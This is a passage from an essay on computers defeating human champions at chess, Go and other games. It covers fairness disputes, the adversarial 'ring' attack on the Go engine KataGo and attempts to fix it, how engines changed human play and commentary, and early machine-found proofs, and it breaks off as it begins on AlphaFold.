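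Kasparov's demand to see the machine's calculations during the match was less reasonable. McDermott said that chess masters can easily read such a log, and compared handing it over to bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his assistants. Human players can study an opponent's past games but not the opponent's private analysis.

Fatigue and illness affect only the human player. Ke Jie said that psychological factors were perhaps "the weakest part of human beings". In checkers, Marion Tinsley had dominated for some forty years and lost only a handful of games. In 1992 he beat Chinook, a program built by Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta, by four wins to two with 33 draws. In their rematch in August 1994, Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws, and Chinook became world champion without having won a game in the match. Doctors found that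 he had cancer, and he died the following year. Chinook's title was valid under the rules, but it did not show that the program was better than Tinsley at his best.

Daniel Dennett, in his essay for MIT Technology Review on the tenth anniversary of the Deep Blue match, wrote that chess players often try to intimidate one another. A computer can't be intimidated, so anyone who beats one has to do it with good moves. In his view, Kasparov and Kramnik had simply failed to do so. Dennett is right that nerves are part of competitive chess. When Kramnik blunders against a machine, he does so for reasons that would also lose him games against people.

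How players see the game and make their moves matters little in board games but can decide the result in video games. Canaan and colleagues note that a camera and a robotic arm would not have made AlphaGo a better Go player or the match any fairer. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each in matches that DeepMind made public in January 2019. StarCraft II players command armies in real time, and the professionals had to move a camera around the map to see what was happening, while AlphaStar could take in the whole visible map at once.

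DeepMind reported that AlphaStar made about 280 actions a minute on average, fewer than the professionals. Critics replied that the average hid AlphaStar's speed in battles, when it reached bursts of more than 1,000 precise actions a minute and directed many separate units at once in a way no human hand could match. MaNa then won a live game against a version that had to move a camera as he did, although one game cannot show that the camera made the difference. Later in 2019 DeepMind tested AlphaStar with a camera and tighter limits on its speed, and it ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players, an excellent result that still left some people ahead of it.

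OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a game between teams of five, drew the same objection. It could read the health of every unit in sight at once, while a person has to click on them one at a time. The technology site Motherboard called this "basically cheating", because tournaments had disqualified human players for using programmable mice.

Canaan and colleagues also notice a double standard. If a person remembers more openings than an opponent, calculates further or copes better with stress, we call it skill, but the same advantages seem unfair in a machine. Trying to remove them leads to absurd results. If the person may use the same opening tables and analysis as the machine, we end up with a person relaying a program's moves in a game against a second copy of it. If we take away everything the machine does by mere calculation, it could not play at all. They conclude that a completely fair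 match would require an opponent that was essentially a flesh-and-blood human.

They are right about complete fairness, but few of the claims people make about these matches depend on it. It doesn't matter that one player never gets tired if the question is which player wins more chess games under the usual rules, but it matters a great deal if the match is supposed to show which of them understands chess better. AlphaStar's bursts of speed matter for the same reason, because DeepMind presented it as a master of strategy and some of its wins came from fast, exact control instead.

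### Can people still beat machines?

Checkers is the only one of these games for which anyone has proved that people cannot beat a perfect opponent. In 2007 Schaeffer and his colleagues finished a computation they had begun in 1989, which showed that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, too many to examine one by one. The team worked out the correct result for every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until the lines they needed reached those positions. A program that follows the proof never loses, but a careful human player can still draw with it. Chess is much further from such a proof because, as the Hannah Arendt Center's *Kasparov on the Human and the Machine* (2010) notes, it has far too many possible games.

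In chess, Kramnik, then world champion, faced Deep Fritz again in Bonn in late 2006, under conditions that met several of Kasparov's old complaints. He had a copy of the program to practise against, and it ran on an ordinary computer with two processors instead of a supercomputer. He lost 4–2, with four draws, and in the second game he overlooked a threat of checkmate in one move. The score alone was weak evidence, since a player who draws half his games against an equal opponent would score at least 4–2 in a six-game match about 19 per cent of the time. But the trend was clear by then, because engines improved every year on cheaper hardware and the best human players did not. Dennett wrote in 2007 that machines could play chess better than any person.

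People can find weaknesses even in very strong programs. OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat OG, the world champion team, in April 2019. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of its competitive games, but one human team beat it ten times in a row.

The most thorough study of such a weakness concerns KataGo, a free Go engine that David Wu released in 2019. It is far stronger than any professional, and many professionals train with it. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues built a program, which they called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random play and learned from games against frozen copies of KataGo rather than from self-play. It faced early, weak versions first and stronger ones as it improved. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

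The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It secured one corner and scattered a few stones through the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, apparently winning, passed, and the adversary passed too. Under the scoring rules in use, the scattered stones prevented KataGo from counting that area, so it lost. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. The team then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

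The adversary they trained against this corrected version built a group of stones that KataGo surrounded with a ring of its own stones, and then the adversary surrounded the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until just before the adversary captured the whole ring, often until one move before. The adversary won 97 per cent of its games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions a move, which is enough to make it much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of the time, though this test had only 50 games.

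This adversary is a terrible Go player. Tony Wang, a Go novice who co-wrote the paper, beat it in two games, by about 65 and 36 points. The team's web page *Human games* lists both. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat novices, yet a novice beats the adversary. The Elo system puts every player on a single scale, so it cannot represent such a cycle. A 97 per cent score against KataGo would place the adversary some 600 points above it, although the adversary plays worse than a beginner against humans.

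People could use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned to play it himself by studying the adversary's games. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Pelrine is one level below the top amateur rank. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat any opponent, human or machine. Other players then used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

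The Financial Times, which broke the story in 2023, called Pelrine's win over KataGo "a surprise reversal of the 2016 computer victory". That treats Pelrine as a representative of humanity, as earlier reports had treated Lee. His win showed that one engine had a weakness, which another computer had found for him. It did not show that people were better at Go than machines, and he would lose to KataGo if he played normally.

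However, the result undermines what nearly everyone assumed about the earlier matches, that every other human would lose if the champion did. Champions are the best players against other people, but a weaker player who knows a particular machine's faults may have a better chance against it. Lev Alburt reasoned this way when he offered to bet on Boris Gulko against Deep Blue. His reasoning was sound, though he may have been wrong about Deep Blue.

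### Why the weakness was hard to repair

Wu quickly changed KataGo's training. From December 2022, a small share of the training games, 0.08 per cent at first, began from positions in which a ring was forming. The original adversary soon stopped winning against the new versions. Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried two more defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, they trained KataGo in nine rounds, each time against an adversary that had learned to beat the previous version. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small neighbouring patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suspected that processing the board in patches caused the weakness, because a network that evaluates a group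 of stones piece by piece might not detect that the pieces form a ring.

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 65,536 | 27% |
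| KataGo, May 2024, newer attacks added to the training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the attackers improved as well as the defenders. But every defence failed against a newly trained attack, and most of the attacks were variations on the ring. The vision transformer won two of three games against professionals but still lost to the ring attack, so patches cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program trained only against opponents that play as it does may never face a ring attack carried out properly, and may learn a way of judging groups that works in every game except those with such attacks.

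The defences did increase the computing power needed for attacks. One fresh attacker won 81 per cent of games against the version with nine rounds of training when that version examined 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. The attacks also became harder for people to copy. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a win by hand for Pelrine over the December 2023 version at its weakest setting, where it examines a single position, but describes the method as difficult for people to learn against stronger settings. So not every good amateur can now beat a Go engine. Someone who knows the trick could beat the best programs of 2022 and early 2023, but beating later versions takes more skill, or a computer to find a new trick.

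The contest was also unfair, this time to the machine. The attackers could practise as long as they liked against a copy of KataGo that never changed, while a human champion who lost to a ring once would look out for it in the next game. Deep Blue could not learn during its match either, but its engineers could alter it overnight. If KataGo's developers had been able to do the same, they could have stopped the first ring attack with a little extra training, but the experiments suggest that a determined attacker would then have found another.

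### Games and intelligence

Of the four claims, the claim that machines have surpassed human intelligence was the most dramatic and had the least support from the matches. Canaan and colleagues found that reports of wins at games often moved on to speculation about machines that would beat people at everything. One article described AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, as "smart and self-aware". They trace the mistake to a habit described by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in which people infer from one good performance what else a player can do. Someone who plays Go as well as Lee can also play on a smaller board, try to lose on purpose, or learn the rules of chess in an afternoon. AlphaGo could do none of these without its engineers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that even AlphaZero, which mastered several games, did not start from nothing, because its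 designers had supplied the rules and the method of searching ahead.

KataGo shows that the inference from winning to understanding can fail even within Go. A beginner can learn to recognise and defend a ring after a short explanation, but KataGo could not after thousands of training games that contained rings. Before the attack, most people would have assumed that a program stronger than every professional understood which stones were in danger.

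Canaan and colleagues go further and argue that no contest could show that a machine has human-level intelligence unless the machine were nearly human in body and upbringing. This claim is too strong. They have shown that no single game is enough, and that two very different players never compete on identical terms. But a system that did well on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, under conditions set out in advance, would give good evidence of general ability even if it had never gone to school or felt tired. Deep Blue and AlphaGo could not have attempted such a test. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu said his team knew they were not building an intelligent machine, only "something that does one computation really well".

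### The player and the toolmakers

Hsu had his own objection to the headlines. His book described the 1997 match as a contest between people in two roles, which Kirkus Reviews' *Behind Deep Blue* summarises as "man-as-toolmaker defeating man-as-performer". Armstrong's review for The Christian Science Monitor also explained that Hsu did not see the result as a machine defeating man, although its headline was *Man: 0 Machine: 1*.

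He had good reasons for this view. In the oral history he describes how the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who played against the machine daily, taught it about open files, the columns of the board that no pawn blocks. Chess books advise putting a rook on one. Benjamin explained that it can be better to line up pieces behind a closed column and keep the option of opening it, and Hsu's team added a bonus for this to the evaluation function. Much of what impressed Kasparov in game 2 came from Benjamin's idea. Deep Blue lined up its pieces behind a closed column, and Kasparov had to defend for hours without knowing when it would open.

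Dennett took the opposite view in his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in 2000, published as *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* He argued that "Deep Blue beat Kasparov," not Murray Campbell or anyone else on the IBM team, since none of them could have produced a winning game against him. He also argued that the people who taught the machine chess have no more claim to its wins than Kasparov's teachers have to his.

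Dennett supports this with a thought experiment in which Dr. Frankenstein builds a creature called Spakesheare, which writes a play, *Spamlet*. If Frankenstein stored the finished text in its memory, he is the author and the creature merely printed it. If he gave it only memories and a wish to write, and it tried out and rejected thousands of ideas on its own, the creature is the author because it did the searching and selecting.

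This test gives a mixed result for the two games Deep Blue won. The grandmaster Nick de Firmian had chosen the opening for game 6, so the machine began with part of its play already in memory. But according to Hsu, his team had looked at that position about two months earlier, and Deep Blue's evaluation had already favoured the side that gave up the knight, because the designers had raised the value of an exposed king. Commercial programs of the time took a pawn back, lost their attack and then lost the game. In game 2, by contrast, the bishop move that astonished Kasparov came from Deep Blue's search. No one on the team had planned it, though Benjamin's idea had helped to create the position.

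Hsu sometimes wrote as if he agreed with Dennett. In the first chapter of his book, which Princeton University Press published online as *Show Time!*, he called a possible victory a momentous event in the history of "men as toolmakers". But he also called the machine Kasparov's "real opponent", a term that doesn't fit an ordinary tool like a hammer. Unlike the makers of such tools, Deep Blue's makers could not do what it did, or predict its moves without running it.

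Dennett's comparison with Kasparov's teachers also has a weak point. Kasparov wanted to win, chose to spend his life on chess and could ignore bad advice. Deep Blue had no desires, and its designers set the numbers it used to judge a position. It earned credit in the sense that its own search found the moves, but praise for an achievement should go to people who set themselves a goal and worked towards it, in this case for twelve years. The Fredkin Prize committee took this view and gave the prize to the machine's builders, Hsu, Campbell and Joseph Hoane.

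Dennett is right that the machine chose the moves, and Hsu is right that the win was the achievement of the few engineers and grandmasters who built the machine. Both describe a defeat of one man, Kasparov, and not of humanity.

AlphaGo strengthens Dennett's answer. Benjamin and his colleagues had written down what makes a chess position good, but DeepMind's engineers did not do this for Go. Training set the numbers the program used to judge positions, so more of the searching and selecting took place inside the machine. The engineers still chose the method, the data and the goal, and Hsu could fairly have called them toolmakers. But they had less knowledge of the game to give their program than Deep Blue's team did. Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul, was among the best Go players at DeepMind, and Lee would have beaten him easily.

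## What happened to chess and Go after the machines won?

Some people expected a game to lose its point once a machine played it better than anyone. When Lee Sedol retired in 2019, DeepLearning.AI asked in *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?* whether there was any reason to keep playing games that AI had mastered. Some amateurs felt the same. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, quotes a reply to a Go player who had complained online that the program's mastery was taking away his interest in playing. Chess players have now lived with superior machines for more than twenty years and Go players for ten, which is long enough to check whether the games lost their point.

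### Players and audiences

Far more people play chess online than did in 1997. Chess.com, the largest chess site, opened in 2007 and announced its 100-millionth member in December 2022. That figure includes duplicate and abandoned accounts, so the timing of the growth is more informative than the total. In November 2020 the company said that 12.2 million people had joined since March, when the pandemic lockdowns began, including 3.2 million in the month after Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a fictional chess prodigy. People watched 41.2 million hours of chess on the streaming site Twitch between March and August 2020, four times as much as in the previous six months.

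The internet, the pandemic and a television series explain this growth better than Deep Blue's victory 23 years earlier. Engines probably helped a little. A bar beside the board now shows which player is winning, even to viewers who can't follow the moves, and anyone can have a game analysed in seconds. Nobody has measured how many people took up chess or stayed with it because of these features. The figures show that enormous numbers of people will play and watch a game that machines play better, but not that the machines attracted them.

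The figures for Go are worse, but AlphaGo is probably not the cause. Japan's annual *Leisure White Paper* estimated that about 6 million people in the country played Go in 2010, 2.5 million in 2015 and 1.3 million in 2022, so the number had more than halved before AlphaGo played Lee. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, a program beat a leading title-holder in the spring of 2017, yet the estimated number of players rose that year from 5.3 million to 7 million. The most likely reason is Sota Fujii, a 14-year-old professional who won his first 29 games in a row and became a national celebrity. By 2022 the estimate had fallen below 5 million.

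In South Korea, Go still has a large audience. *When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026), a study of Korean Go commentary, drew its main sample from more than 28,000 videos on four YouTube channels. Its reported averages imply over 300 million views in total, though one enthusiast can account for hundreds of them.

Contests against machines still attract sponsors too. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, met KataGo in a three-game event named after a brand of mathematics workbooks and a business newspaper. He lost the first game after 245 moves (이, 2026). The headline of that report, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, describes AI as a wall that even Shin could not get over. The teaching site Go Magic advertised its course on the match, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), with the line "Humanity strikes back?" Such matches are still presented as human against machine, although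 the outcome is less uncertain than it once was.

### What happened to skill

Professional Go players got better. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues published the largest study of this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021, and used a modern engine to judge each one. Their measure of decision quality was

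quality = 100 − (W_engine − W_player),

where W_engine is the estimated chance of winning, in per cent, after the engine's preferred move, and W_player is the chance after the move the professional actually played. If the engine's move gives a 55 per cent chance of winning and the player's move gives 52 per cent, the quality is 97. The calculation took 58 billion simulated positions, about 10,000 for each move.

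The average quality of professional Go players' moves changed little for more than six decades, then rose clearly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also began to choose moves that nobody in the records had played in the same position, and these new moves became associated with higher quality. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted professionals to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

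The main weakness of this evidence is that an engine scores the moves. Professionals train with similar engines, so a player who has memorised an engine's first 30 moves will score well on them without necessarily understanding more. The study also compares one period with another, and other things changed after 2016.

An earlier paper by the same group, which Minocher describes, deals with the second problem. South Korean men must do military service, and professionals had no access to Go programs while serving. Across 1.3 million moves, decision quality improved among players with access but not among those without it. The improvement began after free programs let players see the lines an engine had considered and its estimates for each, not when DeepMind published AlphaGo's games. Soldiers have less time for any kind of practice, which could account for part of the gap, but it would not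 explain why the improvement began when the free programs appeared. The programs therefore probably did make players better.

Lee told an audience in July 2026 that the strongest players make the best use of AI and have pulled further ahead (서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026)). Many people had expected engines to level the field, because a teenager in a small town can now consult an engine stronger than any champion. In September, Lee called the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo one of "heaven and earth", according to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다[AI월드 2026]*. Lee is well placed to judge, but he no longer competes, and these are his opinions rather than measurements.

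### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Players usually learn from an engine by checking what move it would play in a particular position. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead looked inside AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, for general ideas that human players lacked. They then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

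AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues took a line of play that the program's search preferred and a line it had rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the space of these numbers along which the preferred line always scored at least as high:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ at every step t.

Here z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the lists for the two lines after t moves, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising that sum makes most of the entries zero, which keeps the concept simple.

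Most of the concepts the team found this way were useless or already familiar, so they filtered the results. First they tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the finished one. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only the concepts that positions from AlphaZero's own games could represent better than positions from human games could, which removed 27 per cent of the rest.

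Each grandmaster solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before the lesson and 47 per cent after it. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could attack it, then moved it back. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to its final square, which seems to save time but does not draw the pawn forward.

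The result is encouraging but weak. The players' scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 of a puzzle per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, since those counts imply at least 0.3, though the gain would still be more than twice the error. A bigger problem is that no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have prompted the players to look for strange moves, although they think players of this strength already do so.

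Some ideas did not transfer. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a concept that involved playing for space while a pawn behind. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected its move in a later puzzle because Black could keep the extra pawn. Grandmasters also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The team could not name most of the concepts, so the players had to learn them from examples.

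AlphaZero seems to have influenced how top players play chess. In 2017 it beat Stockfish, then the strongest engine, by 28 wins to none with 72 draws. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) wrote that leading players seemed to push the pawn on the edge of the board more often afterwards. They called this evidence anecdotal, and expected AlphaZero's style to seem less alien as people adopted it.

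### Playing with an engine instead of against one

Kasparov was among the first to ask whether a person and a program could play better together than either could alone. In June 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, he played a match in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov, another top player. Each had a computer running a chess program beside him. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

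In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which teams could use any combination of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with strong machines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three computers. Kasparov made the result famous in his 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*. He argued that the amateurs had won because they were better at directing their programs, choosing which positions to examine more deeply. He thought a good method of working with a machine mattered more than the strength of the player or the computer.

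People have often repeated this as a general law about humans and AI, but it rests on one tournament. The result also depended on the engines of 2005, which still misjudged some positions that a careful person could identify. The best engines are now rated about 700 Elo points above the best human. The two sets of ratings come from different opponents and are only roughly comparable, but under the Elo formula such a gap gives the human an expected score of less than 2 per cent. A person who overrules such an engine will usually replace a good move with a worse one.

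Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult engines, is the closest thing to an ongoing test of whether a human partner still adds anything to an engine. In recent world championship finals, players have drawn nearly all their games. Any human contribution is no longer enough to win many games, though a modest one could be hidden by so many draws.

A person can still add to an engine's analysis when the opponent is also human. Miller and colleagues point out that a perfect player would treat all drawn positions as equal, but people find some much harder to hold than others. A grandmaster preparing for a game can therefore use an engine to look for sound positions where the particular opponent is likely to go wrong. Most human-engine partnership in professional chess now works this way, with the engine helping before the game and the human playing alone.

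### Lee's retirement

Lee submitted his resignation to the Korea Baduk Association on 19 November 2019, aged 36, after 24 years as a professional. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the top player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Many reports gave only that reason, but Gizmodo reported that he was also leaving because of a dispute over how the association used members' fees, for which he was suing it.

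Lee Sedol had already quarrelled with the Korean Go association and stopped playing once, seven years before he faced AlphaGo. The Japanese Go association's *History of Topics 2009* (2009), which spells his name Yi, reports that he announced an 18-month break from play that year. He had been staying away from ceremonies and arguing with the Korean association over its share of international prize money.

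Even so, AI was a real reason for Lee Sedol's retirement. In an interview with *The New York Times*, reprinted by The Star as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he said that losing had meant "my entire world was collapsing". He had learned Go as an art in which a player's style expressed a personality, and he felt that the program had replaced this with efficiency. "I could no longer enjoy the game," he said. "So I retired." He also worried that people no longer felt the same awe at creativity and originality.

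Lee Sedol sounded happier a few months earlier in *8 years later* (Lee, 2024), published on Google's website, where he wrote that players around the world had used AlphaGo to look for new moves and ideas. Google had a reason to publish the happier account, but he may well have believed both. In 2026 he described himself as someone who had lost his job to AI, and told others not to panic (연 (2026), in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다"...이세돌 교수[AI WORLD 2026]*). Kasparov described himself the same way that year, though the description fits Lee better.

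For his farewell in December 2019, Lee played three games against HanDol, a Korean program. According to the American Go E-Journal, he won the first with a two-stone advantage, lost the second on equal terms and lost the third in his home county of Sinan. He said afterwards that some younger players would have beaten the program.

Lee's brother, Lee Sang Hoon, is also a professional and was just as shocked in 2016, but he still competes and trains with AI. Most other professionals also kept playing. Lee Sedol had more to lose than most of them because he had been one of the best players in the world.

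### Cheating and sameness

Engines have made cheating much easier. In 1997 a cheat would have needed a grandmaster as an accomplice, but now a phone is enough. In 2019 officials at a tournament in Strasbourg caught Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet cubicle, and he later lost his grandmaster title. Go has the same problem. In 2020 the Korea Baduk Association suspended a 13-year-old professional for a year for using AI in an online game.

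Suspicion of cheating with engines may do more damage than the cheating itself. An unexpectedly brilliant move can now raise doubts about a player as well as improve their reputation. In September 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, withdrew from a tournament after losing to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American, and later accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted using engines in some online games when he was younger but denied doing so at the board, and nobody has produced proof that he did. Such cases are hard to settle because a strong player needs only one or two hints in a game, too few for statistics to detect reliably.

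Players also complain that openings have become alike, because everyone consults similar programs. In Go, teachers used to warn beginners against invading a corner early at the point three lines from each edge. AlphaGo's successor Master did this regularly, and professionals soon copied it. Shin and colleagues found that new moves became more common, but openings could still have become alike. A move that nobody played before 2016 counts as new in a record going back to 1950, even if half the profession plays it the following year.

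In chess, all twelve regular games of the 2018 world championship match ended in draws. Engines are only part of the explanation, because memorised openings were a problem before engines became strong. In 1996, a year before Deep Blue's victory, the former world champion Bobby Fischer announced a variant to solve this problem, now called Chess960. The pieces on the back row start in a random order, so prepared openings are useless. Carlsen, who gave up the classical title in 2023 for lack of motivation, has since helped to promote Chess960.

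### Who explains the game now?

Strong players used to be the final authority on what a good move was, but chess masters lost some of this role after Deep Blue. Minocher cites interviews that the American Go Association held with chess grandmasters to learn what Go players should expect. One said that weak and middling players could now get solid analysis from a computer, which changed the master's role. Another had once needed seven or eight players to help him prepare for games and no longer needed any, which saved him trouble but ended a source of work for the other players.

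Minocher read the American Go Association's newsletters from 2016 to 2020, along with 837 posts from the same period with "AlphaGo" in the title on r/baduk, Reddit's Go forum. In January 2016 an editorial in *Nature* had compared such machines to oracles that would "demand faith". The forum's players were more practical, asking whether a program could explain its moves, set exercises and help amateurs find their mistakes.

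Go players could not use AlphaGo themselves, because DeepMind never released it. In October 2017 the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto calculated that repeating the training of AlphaGo Zero on his own computer would take about 1,700 years, and asked for volunteers. They lent their computers, and by February 2021 their program, Leela Zero, had played more than 21 million games against itself. Michael Redmond, who had commentated on AlphaGo's match in Seoul, used Leela Zero to analyse AlphaGo's games.

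Minocher calls this resistance, by which players took back a game that a company had claimed to master. That fits the decision to build a free program, but many of the players seem to have wanted AlphaGo itself and settled for making a copy. The posts also come from a mostly North American forum, so they are weak evidence of how professionals in Korea, China or Japan felt. More usefully, Minocher found that amateurs with a superhuman program at home still paid stronger players for lessons, because the program showed them which move was best but not why.

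Go commentators have had to adapt to AI on air. Kwak studied 609 Korean videos from 2016 to 2025, about 1,900 hours, and searched the transcripts for mentions of AI or its estimates. In a sample of 54 television broadcasts from 2021 onwards, a graph of the engine's estimated winning chances was on screen 98 per cent of the time. Yet on BadukTV, the only channel with recordings from the whole decade, just 2.6 per cent of sentences from 2021 onwards referred to AI or its numbers, up from 0.4 per cent just after AlphaGo's victory.

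The kind of reference also changed. In 2016 and 2017, 76 per cent of these sentences on BadukTV named AI without quoting a number or graph. After 2021 the figure was 36 per cent across the two television channels, and most of the other sentences gave winning chances or points without mentioning their source. The trend is less consistent on BadukTV alone, where the share fell to 41 per cent and then rose to 50. Kwak interprets the change as a sign that AI has become a routine part of commentary, but adds that transcripts alone cannot show whether commentators now think about AI differently or are just following the broadcasting habit of not describing what viewers can see, although they still read the numbers aloud.

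During the first game in Seoul, a BadukTV commentator guessed that AI might take longer than expected to catch up with people. Later commentators say "This side looks good" while pointing at a move the engine has marked on the board, and viewers can't tell whose opinion they are hearing. Viewers defer to the engine more often than they question it, though one wrote in a live chat that KataGo's reading of the position was weak.

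Commentators still do what the graph cannot, explaining what a change in the numbers means and warning viewers when the engine's best move is, as one of them put it, "hard for a human to find".

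## When a machine discovery is announced, is the result new and correct?

Experts can take months to establish whether an announced machine discovery is new and correct. The result may be wrong, already published, or much smaller than the headline suggests. A game of chess or Go, by contrast, has a clear result as soon as it ends, and nobody has to check whether the win is new. Kasparov suspected the IBM team of cheating, but he never disputed the score.

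### The Logic Theorist and the Robbins problem

In January 1956 Herbert Simon told his students that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. He meant the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program they designed with the programmer Cliff Shaw. It first ran on a computer that summer. In 1957 Simon cited the program as evidence for his forecast that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years.

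The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards. To prove a statement B, it looked for an axiom or known theorem of the form "A implies B", then tried to prove A. To prove "A implies C", it looked for a theorem "A implies B", then tried to prove "B implies C". It also tested whether replacing the letters in a known theorem would produce the statement directly.

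Newell, Shaw and Simon gave their program, the Logic Theorist, the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and it proved 38. The proofs were easy to check because every step followed one of a few fixed rules. None of the theorems was new, but one proof was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. Russell wrote that he was delighted. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* reportedly rejected a paper on the shorter proof because the theorem was elementary.

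In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved more than 200 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in about three minutes of computing time. It used a systematic procedure that always works for this simple kind of logic, so proving the theorems did not require a thinking machine. Newell and Simon cared more about whether a program could solve problems by human rules of thumb. Their Logic Theorist showed that one could, though its contribution to mathematics was one shorter proof.

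The Robbins problem was really open. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three laws are enough to produce the whole of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them state that the order and grouping of a sum do not matter. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x,

where + means "or" and n means "not". Anyone can confirm that Boolean algebra obeys this equation. Robbins wanted to know whether everything that obeys the three laws is a Boolean algebra, and neither he nor the logician Alfred Tarski, who passed the problem on to students, could tell.

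In October 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, searched for about eight days and found a proof that every Robbins algebra is Boolean. Computers had helped prove famous theorems before, including the four-colour theorem in 1976, but people had worked out the argument and used the machine to check cases. EQP found the chain of equations itself. Steve Winker had shown in the 1980s that a Robbins algebra must be Boolean if it meets a certain extra condition, and EQP proved that the condition always holds. The proof had only about a dozen main steps, so people could check it by hand.

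That December Gina Kolata reported the proof in the *New York Times* under the headline "With Major Math Proof, Brute Computers Show Flash of Reasoning Power". Five months later Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and many commentators dismissed its win as brute force. Both programs succeeded by searching very many possibilities using rules that people had written. The proof was new and correct, but "major" somewhat overstated the importance of a question that few mathematicians had worked on. If it counts as the important new theorem that Simon predicted, it came 29 years after his deadline.

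### AlphaFold and the word "solved"

AlphaFold is a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It had the best kind of test, one that other people had designed and whose answers it could not have seen. The test was CASP, a contest held since 1994. Its organizers ask laboratories for the sequences of proteins whose shapes they have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Teams submit predicted shapes, and judges who know the teams only by number compare the predictions with the experimental results.

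The main score, called GDT, runs from 0 to 100:

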